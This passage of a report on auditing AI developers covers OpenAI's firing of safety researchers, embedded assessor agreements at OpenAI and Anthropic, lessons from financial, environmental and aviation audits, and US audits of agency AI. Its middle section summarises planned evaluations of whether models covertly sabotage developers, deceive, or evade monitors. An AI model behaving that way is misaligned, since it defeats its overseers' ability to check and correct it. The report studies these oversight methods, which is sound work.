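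Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that a manager told him he was being fired for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believes he was really fired for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing its intellectual property. The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged it to keep working with outside researchers.

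OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, refers to a breach of trust that went beyond what their letter described. It also says the company has never fired anyone for raising concerns and is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported an allegation that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

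Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the public evidence which account is true. Both could be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that the company enforces only against critics. An auditor could learn more by reading the policy and the investigation file, and by comparing how OpenAI treated the researchers with how it treated other employees who mishandled similar material. This would make it fairly easy to check OpenAI's claim that it forgives honest mistakes.

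The company dismissed METR's main contact, who says it was over how he spoke to METR. Whether or not he is right, employees who saw this happen have a reason to say less to any assessor. Written rules on what staff may tell an assessor would protect both the company's secrets and its employees.

### Employee-level access at Anthropic

In mid-October Anthropic put its pledge into practice for one assessor, METR. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues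 who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms resulted from some bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

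Anthropic gives other assessors less access. It is setting up three tiers, and METR is the only assessor in the highest, so Anthropic has kept its promise only to METR, which it chose. Assessors in the middle tier see more than those in the lowest and can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

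Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators permanently station examiners in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens the company's case, because big banks get whole teams of examiners and have been through decades of inspection. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

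Krell is right that METR cannot read everything, but a small team can still learn a good deal if it picks its own samples. METR's freedom to choose them matters more than the size of its team. The more important difference from banking is that Anthropic made this arrangement voluntarily, while a bank has no legal right to ask its examiners to leave.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers them access "based on what each evaluation needs". This can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). OpenAI says the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

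Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. It will test four claims, including that training did not reward such behaviour and that models have not attempted it during internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitors again. Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.

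Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may make models safer, but it is closer to an internal audit than an independent one because its main user is the company being examined.

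The table compares the reported terms with METR's terms at Anthropic. A dash means that the news coverage (ITPro and NPR for OpenAI's agreements, NDTV for Anthropic's) doesn't mention a term, though the contracts may still cover it.

| Term | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | – | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
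| Access | Selected models, code, training data and logs, for four agreed claims | Inner workings of models in training | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected safety tests, transcripts, safety cases | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams |
| Staff interviews | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | – | – | – | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
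| Company approves the assessor's staff | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Payment | – | – | None, under METR's standard policy | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | None, under METR's standard policy |
| Redaction | Confidential details, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential details | Confidential details | Non-public details; no published results on internal-only models | Narrow categories only |
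| Route for disputes | Apollo can explain publicly how limits affect its conclusions | – | – | OpenAI contact, then executives, then a board committee | METR can challenge redactions publicly |

The terms on interviews are strict. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's staff, OpenAI must be told before any substantive conversation. Few employees with a complaint about a manager would go ahead knowing that the company would hear about the conversation first. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

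Transluce's agreement has the most detailed protections. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will publish which extra access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive Transluce's full findings without redactions, so its members could compare them with what managers had told them about the tests. Transluce can also take a dispute directly to the committee. The public will see less, because Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, which receive the least outside scrutiny.

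### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", the phrase Altman had used in September. Transluce has little reason to understate its access, so this is strong evidence that OpenAI had not yet done what Altman promised.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, another NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow scopes. She says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments because nobody forced OpenAI to arrange them, but notes that its announcement mentions the White House Accord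 and not the pledge.

OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use.

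Both descriptions can be accurate, because access can be deep but narrow. Apollo will see training data and reasoning records that outsiders have seldom seen, but only for claims and models that OpenAI has agreed to. An employee with the same records could also look through a neighbouring team's files and ask unwelcome questions. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. The pledge has not yet been fulfilled, but it has not been abandoned either, and the terms of the 2027 assessment will be a fair test of it.

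OpenAI's need to protect its secrets does not fully explain the difference. Anthropic has similar secrets and also fears losing them to rivals, yet it let METR's staff use its internal systems while withholding a few categories of information.

### Which level, and which failures?

OpenAI's November agreements fall between Level 1 and Level 2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed. Apollo's agreement comes closest to Level 2, with four months on site, access to training records and some interviews, but OpenAI limits Apollo to four claims about models and approves the people it may interview. Transluce has six weeks, which is within the usual length of a Level 1 audit, but it will read safety cases and internal transcripts that a Level 1 auditor would not normally get.

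METR's access at Anthropic could support a Level 2 audit, and the team's continuing presence resembles Level 3. The arrangement falls short of Level 3 because Anthropic withholds model architecture and no outside oversight body is due to receive unredacted reports. METR has not yet done a Level 2 audit. In October and November it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, the same kind of work it did before it had this access.

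These assessors have found faulty controls more often than any other failure, and they should find more under the November agreements. The agreements are less suited to finding cases where a company broke its own policies. For example, Apollo could discover that a model attempted sabotage during internal use without learning whether managers then followed the company's rules. METR has a better chance of finding such violations at Anthropic, where its review also covers the company's practices.

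Information that staff withhold from their superiors will be hard to find at OpenAI while the company approves whom Apollo can interview. The best prospect is Transluce's direct line to the board committee, which would work only if its members read the report closely and asked managers about the differences. None of the reported scopes covers conflicts of interest.

Hidden activity remains the largest gap in outside assessment, because OpenAI chooses the models and training runs its assessors start from. METR's staff at Anthropic might come across an unlisted model while using the internal systems, but neither ITPro nor NDTV reports that they have access to records of total computing use.

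## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

OpenAI and Anthropic picked their own assessors in 2026 and can choose not to invite them back. Most auditors work on similar terms, in both accounting and AI. Some still report honestly. But in the strongest experiment on the question, auditors hired by their clients often reported false results, and they became far more truthful when someone else chose them, paid them and rechecked their work.

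### How an auditor comes to depend on its client

A company can shop for a lenient auditor, set the fee and limit what the auditor sees. It can also hire a different auditor the next year, as X did after a critical audit, and it may later offer the auditor's staff their best-paid jobs. Even without a bribe, an auditor who wants to be rehired can give the company the benefit of the doubt on a borderline question.

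*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. There are very few frontier AI developers to audit, so an auditor that offends one could lose a large share of its income.

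### A trial with polluting factories

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to undergo yearly environmental audits. The state's High Court ordered the audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits a year. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the samples.

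Duflo, Greenstone and their co-researchers Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants and changed four things for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Other plants paid 24,000 rupees on average.
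3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the engineers' reading from the auditor's and dividing the difference by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the engineers' readings for that pollutant. They then averaged the scores across pollutants.

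The engineers also visited plants under the old system and found that the auditors' reports were badly wrong. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

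The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so the difference probably came from the incentives rather than the honesty of particular firms.

The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly by releasing cleaner waste water; the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. These plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, compared with under 10% where a plant was less than 50% over. An honest report on an AI company would probably have a similar effect only if someone with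 power over the company acted on it.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised that step. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. Some findings about AI developers would also be harder to check, because an engineer can measure a chimney again but cannot repeat a conversation in which a manager told a tester to keep quiet.

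### What changed after Enron

Enron, a US energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators began looking into the company, and the scandal put the firm out of business.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the public companies they audit. The audited company still pays the auditor, but the act made its independent directors, instead of its managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. The act also required the lead audit partner to rotate off a client after five years, and made members of the audit team wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission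 (SEC), the US markets regulator, wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, but the act did not require it.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that registers, inspects and disciplines auditors under the SEC's supervision. Its inspectors examine parts of selected audits and publish the share in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates for the six largest firms, which the board published in August 2026.

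| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Auditors who draw less public attention have done worse. Inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Progress has not been steady either. The combined share of Big Four audits that inspectors faulted rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

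These rates overstate how often audits fail. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), the board chooses most audits because they look risky, and a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. All eight deficient KPMG audits came from this group, and none of the 12 picked at random was deficient.

The individual findings are more useful for AI than the rates. In one audit, KPMG relied on a lender's yearly review of its own loan ratings without taking into account that the review was unfinished. An AI auditor could make the same mistake with a developer's safety tests. In another audit, KPMG's published report described procedures it had not carried out. Readers of either report could not have known about these failures, which is a strong argument for inspecting auditors.

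The rules on independence have not stopped breaches. KPMG told inspectors that it had found 19 possible breaches in a year at 17 clients, about 2% of those it audited. Seven involved investments in audit clients. KPMG itself judged that none had impaired its objectivity.

### When the inspectors come under pressure

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in a single year. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) doubts that better auditing explains the whole fall. The article puts the odds that EY's improvement was due to chance at 1 in 6,000, although the PCAOB warns that its inspection results may not be comparable from year to year.

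The author suspects that the regulator has become more lenient, though he admits that this explanation is speculative. Under President Trump, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. An audit firm can challenge draft findings before the board and then ask the SEC to review them, both confidentially. Because the law keeps the drafts secret, the public cannot rule out the author's explanation. An inspectorate for AI auditors should therefore have to publish the number of findings it drops after a firm objects.

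### Boeing's own certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers such as Boeing appoint employees to approve much of the design. These employees are supposed to act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Congressional investigators found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

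There is a good case for delegating certification to a company's own staff, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any official could. AI developers' staff will likewise know their models better than officials do, and a regulator short of experts will be tempted to let them certify those models. The Boeing case suggests that such staff need a protected way to report problems to the regulator, and that the regulator needs enough experts of its own to ask for the test results.

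### Independence rules for AI auditors

The Illinois bans on result-based fees and on financial ties beyond the audit would stop a company from paying only for a favourable report, as Gujarat's plants could. The company could still replace a critical auditor the following year.

California's AB 1405 sets out three further restrictions, which Mondaq (2026) summarises. An auditor may not take on an audit if any financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. The state can investigate breaches and remove an auditor from its register.

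These rules address the kind of conflict Andersen had at Enron. Like Gujarat's old safeguards, they let the company choose and pay the auditor. The 12-month restriction covers only moves from the company to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, which would also deal with an auditor who goes easy on a developer in the hope of a job there.

People already move between developers, research groups and government. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of California's frontier AI law, lists 13 authors. One now works for Anthropic, another for the state's Office of Emergency Services and two for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Dean Ball, who advised on the study and co-wrote Brundage's audit proposal, now works at OpenAI. Such moves spread scarce expertise and are not evidence of bias. But an auditor negotiating for a job with a developer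 should have to stop auditing it, just as an official in that position should stop regulating it.

### Assessors who refuse payment

METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's agents, takes no payment from the developers it assesses. It can afford to refuse because donations have grown. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The commitments may cover several years, so the figures are not strictly comparable. At $5 million each, $71 million would pay for about 14 of the yearly Level 3 audits described earlier.

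Donors to an auditor may have opinions about AI or money invested in it, and they can stop giving. If the law requires an audit every year, the auditor needs a steadier source of income than donations.

Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting and technology company, to embed staff from Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Anthropic defends this as a response to urgent need, but concedes that paying an assessor this way is a problem and says that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

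An assessor that refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's permission for access. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they must be cautious because they hope the companies will invite them back. The researchers who signed September's letter on standards suggested that companies admit several groups and give each the same access as their own safety staff. It would then be harder for a developer to punish one critic without the others noticing. The developer could still refuse them all, so only a legal right of access would end this form of dependence.

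### An internal auditor who answers to the board

Internal auditors are company employees or contractors, so in one respect they are less independent than outsiders. But a good internal audit function can bypass the managers who control what outsiders see. Gomez and colleagues describe how a frontier developer could set one up, with a chief audit executive who would identify the most serious risks and propose a plan of reviews for the board to approve.

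The plan could cover three layers. At the model level, auditors would check whether tests for dangerous abilities and filters on harmful answers work. At the system level, they would check access controls, monitoring and the security of model weights. At the governance level, they would check who can approve or stop a release and whether warnings reach senior people. Gomez and colleagues expect model-level findings to go out of date fastest and to cost the most. Governance changes more slowly, and existing audit methods suit it well. They cite an estimate that developers release major models about every 110 days, so a yearly model audit could miss three releases.

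A developer could run internal audit with its own staff, hire an outside firm to do all of it, or combine the two. Outsiders are more independent but increase the risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues favour a combination, in which an internal chief brings in outside specialists and decides how much each can see. This seems sensible, provided only the board can dismiss the chief or cut the budget. Otherwise, managers could remove auditors who had criticised their teams. Internal audit offers little protection if the board itself wants to ignore a danger, which is more likely where a founder dominates the company.

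### Comparing the remedies

The evidence for the remedies varies a good deal, and each weakens a different form of dependence.

| Remedy | What it weakens | Evidence | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled or public funding | The company's control over the fee | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package | Someone must set fair fees and make companies contribute |
| Assigned auditors | The company's power to choose and replace | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package | Few firms are qualified, and each needs time to learn how a company works |
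| Cooling-off periods | The pull of past and future jobs | Part of US financial audit rules; no direct test of their effect | They shrink a small pool of experts |
| Repeat checks | The auditor's chance of getting away with false or careless work | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package | Models change, and some judgements have no correct reading |
| A body that inspects auditors | Tolerance of poor audits | The PCAOB has found many deficient audits | Political pressure and secret appeals |
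| Internal audit that reports to the board | Managers' control over what the board hears | Standard in listed companies, though Boeing's survey of its certifiers shows that staff can still feel pressure | The company still employs or hires the auditors |

Duflo and colleagues explain why a single remedy may fail. If auditors are paid more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money without doing more. If someone checks their work but companies still choose them, a reputation for leniency still helps them win business. If an authority assigns auditors but sets the fee too low, they cannot afford to do the job properly.

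For AI, the best arrangement is probably for a public body to assign the auditor and collect the fee from the developer, and for inspectors to recheck a random sample of the auditor's work. If inspectors repeat 20% of the checks, an auditor who falsifies five results has about a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8⁵). Inspectors could rerun model tests, retest a permission setting or compare a signature date with the server log. Auditors need assignments longer than a year, which Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex clients, because a frontier developer is certainly a complex client.

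Accuracy bonuses transfer less well to AI audits. They suit pollution readings, but a bonus for agreeing with a second auditor about where a safety threshold should be would reward conventional opinions.

### Private or government auditors

Government auditors do not need to win business. A legislature can give them the right to enter, read unredacted files and return uninvited, and a regulator can act on what they find. They also answer to the public, which bears much of the risk from frontier AI but has no say in hiring a private auditor.

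However, governments struggle to recruit AI specialists and are exposed to politics. A new administration can weaken an inspectorate by changing its leaders and cutting its budget, as happened recently at the PCAOB. Gujarat turned to private auditors because state inspections seemed to be failing. A government may also want its own country's AI companies to win, or may be one of their largest customers.

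Brundage and colleagues argue that private auditors, whether for-profit or non-profit, can build expertise faster than a government agency, change methods quickly and compete on quality. They add that a private audit need not rely on one government's goodwill. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, organisations tend to do the minimum, and assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

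Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, wants governments to license private verifiers. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would bring licensed verifiers into federal law. Fathom helped draft it, and OpenAI supports the provision.

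A licence would keep out incompetent auditors and give the state a way to punish bad ones. But if the developer still chose among the licensed firms, they would compete for its approval, as Gujarat's certified auditors did. California's advisers have suggested that the state might assign auditors to companies, which would deal with this problem. Private specialists could then do most of the work. Government experts, such as those at the UK AI Security Institute, could repeat a random sample of it, and a regulator could act on the results.

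## What do public auditors find when governments use AI?

Public auditors do not need to win business from the bodies they audit, but they are still exposed to political pressure. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. In 2026, US auditors nevertheless reported many failures in how agencies manage AI, including missing staff, records and risk assessments, and systems that agencies had left off their own lists of AI systems. They seldom tested whether the systems make good decisions.

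### How a public auditor works on AI

A public auditor starts by choosing criteria. For most US agencies, these come from Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for these systems. They must write an impact assessment of each system that covers its purpose, data quality and possible effects, and safely stop using any system that does not meet the minimum practices.

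The auditor then obtains the agency's use-case inventory, the list of AI systems that a US agency must publish every year under a 2022 law. OMB's guidance tells agencies to include pilots and systems they retired within the past year, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, 70% more than the year before.

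Auditors can't examine 3,600 systems closely, so they pick a few, usually from among the riskiest. For each one, they ask for the documents the memo requires, then interview the people who built the system and the people who run it. The agency sees a draft and replies to its recommendations, and the auditors publish the report with the reply. Later they check whether the agency has done what it agreed to do.

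M-25-21 works well as an audit criterion because it requires specific documents by a deadline. An auditor can check whether an impact assessment exists, and officials can hardly dispute the finding, but judging whether the assessment is any good is much harder. Each agency also decides which of its own systems count as high-impact, much as New York employers decide whether the city's hiring law covers their software.

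M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, so auditors of weapons or surveillance tools need other criteria. GAO's 2021 AI Accountability Framework groups good practice under governance, data, performance and monitoring.

### Three people to oversee the Pentagon's AI

In an audit published on October 14, 2026, GAO compared the Pentagon's conduct with the department's own principles and plans. The Pentagon set out six tenets of "responsible AI" in a 2021 memo, including real-time monitoring of systems in use. It later wrote a strategy with 64 planned efforts to put the tenets into practice. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

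The office in charge, the Responsible AI Division, had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. It also runs a council where different parts of the department share advice on the tenets, but the council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped solve problems they ran into during the gap. The division's managers said they had been busy with other work, such as guidance on generative AI.

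GAO also surveyed officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools to identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR report, reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in the field. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

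Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The officials were also describing their own work, which makes their admissions of problems more believable than their reassurances, since an official gains nothing by inventing a gap in monitoring. GAO's evidence is strong on whether the Pentagon can oversee its AI, but weak on whether a given targeting tool mistakes civilians for soldiers, because GAO did not test the weapons.

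GAO also cannot say that a project broke a rule by ignoring the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a formal department instruction, although the department has signalled that staff should apply them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly on military AI is the greater danger. If the department's leaders hold that view, they may have left the seven posts empty on purpose, and a reminder from auditors is unlikely to get them filled.

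### Tax models with missing records

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, listed 225 AI uses in its inventory in December 2025. In autumn 2026 its watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reported on five high-impact ones that the agency was already using to help decide which tax returns to examine. Two had no written impact assessment, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21.

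TIGTA also asked how the IRS knew that the data behind the models was good enough. Staff said they had checked the data for all five models and found it fit for use, but the agency could produce records of its testing for only one. Managers admitted that they had not made written procedures a priority, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

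The staff may well be right, but without records nobody can repeat their checks or learn what they overlooked. There was some reason for doubt, because all five models draw on a data warehouse whose own web page advises staff not to use it in place of the original systems when making operational decisions. An auditor could have checked whether the data was bad by comparing a few hundred tax records from the warehouse with the originals and counting the mismatches.

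GAO counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that 65 of them were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. The remaining 61 match the number of IRS uses that FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reports in the public inventory. TIGTA's higher figure for December may reflect growth, a different way of counting, or both. The public can see only some of the IRS's AI uses, mostly for lawful reasons.

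GAO found that even the IRS's full internal list left out AI tools that support criminal investigations, as Collins reported in *GAO Report Reveals Gaps in IRS AI Workforce Planning, Inventory Management* (2026). More than a quarter of the entries also lacked a statement of expected benefits.

### A $300,000 pilot that was not on the list

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small companies, published its first AI inventory in March 2026, about two months late. In January it had signed a $300,000 deal with Palantir, a data analysis company, for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. The SBA's inspector general found that the inventory omitted this pilot. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* also reports that the agency had not finished an AI strategy, had no process for identifying high-impact uses, and had an AI governance board that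 had not yet met.

The SBA may have left the pilot out of its March inventory because the inventory covered 2025 and the agency signed the deal in January 2026. But an annual inventory will often miss new systems when they matter most. By July the SBA had turned the pilot into a full deployment, according to *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (Smith, 2026).

The inspector general also believed that the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact AI. SBA managers disagreed, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The managers have a case if investigators examine each flagged loan afresh and often clear the borrower, but if staff nearly always accept the flag, the model is in effect making the decision.

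The SBA has suspended more than 150,000 borrowers in five states over suspected fraud, which bars them from further SBA loans. Smith does not link those suspensions to Palantir's software. An auditor could check for a link by tracing what first drew attention to each borrower in a sample of those suspended. The same sample would show how often staff overrule the model, which would do much to settle the argument about the label.

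The Department of Veterans Affairs had a similar dispute over chat tools that help clinical staff. Its leaders compared generative AI to a search engine and wanted to remove barriers to its use. Its inspector general called the comparison flawed, because generative AI combines information instead of just finding it, and recommended that the department evaluate the tools as high-impact. Both sides could cite M-25-21, which tells agencies to cut unnecessary bureaucracy and also to manage the risks of high-impact AI. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports the inspector general's concern that the instruction to cut bureaucracy had weakened the instruction to manage risks.

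### Why contract records expose undeclared systems

Officials usually compile an AI inventory by asking colleagues what they are using, and a colleague can forget, misunderstand the question or prefer not to answer. Different people keep the contract records, which the agency needs to pay its suppliers, so a purchase still appears there if the system is left off the inventory. An auditor can compare the two lists to find purchases with no matching entry. Federal contract documents describe the Palantir deal as a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", which would be enough to prompt an auditor to ask about it.

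The method should catch a large share of systems because about 80% of the IRS's AI uses in June 2025 involved contracting, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* (2026).

Comparing the lists can also help the auditor estimate how many systems are on neither. Suppose an inventory lists 60 AI systems, and a search of contract records finds 40. If 30 of those 40 are on the inventory, it includes three quarters of the systems found through contracts. If it includes the same share of all the agency's systems, the agency has about 80 (60 ÷ 0.75). About 20 systems are then missing from the inventory. The contract search found ten of them, so about ten are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

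The estimate assumes that a system's chance of being on one list does not depend on whether it is on the other. Large, well-known purchases are probably more likely than small ones to be on both, in which case the true number of missing systems is higher than estimated.

Contract records also miss some uses of AI. They do not show models that an agency's staff built or free chatbots that employees open in a browser. A supplier may add AI features to software that the agency bought years ago, under a contract that never mentions AI. A search for "artificial intelligence" would also miss a contract with a vague title that uses the word "Bootcamp" instead.

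Auditors can fill some of these gaps with records from an agency's IT staff, but those records can be incomplete too. In May 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Agriculture reported on 82 known AI uses. Of these, 73 were missing from the department's cybersecurity tracking system and had no authorisation to operate, the formal approval that a US agency gives a system after a security review. Two of the nine authorised systems lacked required security documents (Jamison, *OIG Finds Cybersecurity, Governance Gaps in USDA AI Systems*, 2026).

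### Approval before use in Virginia

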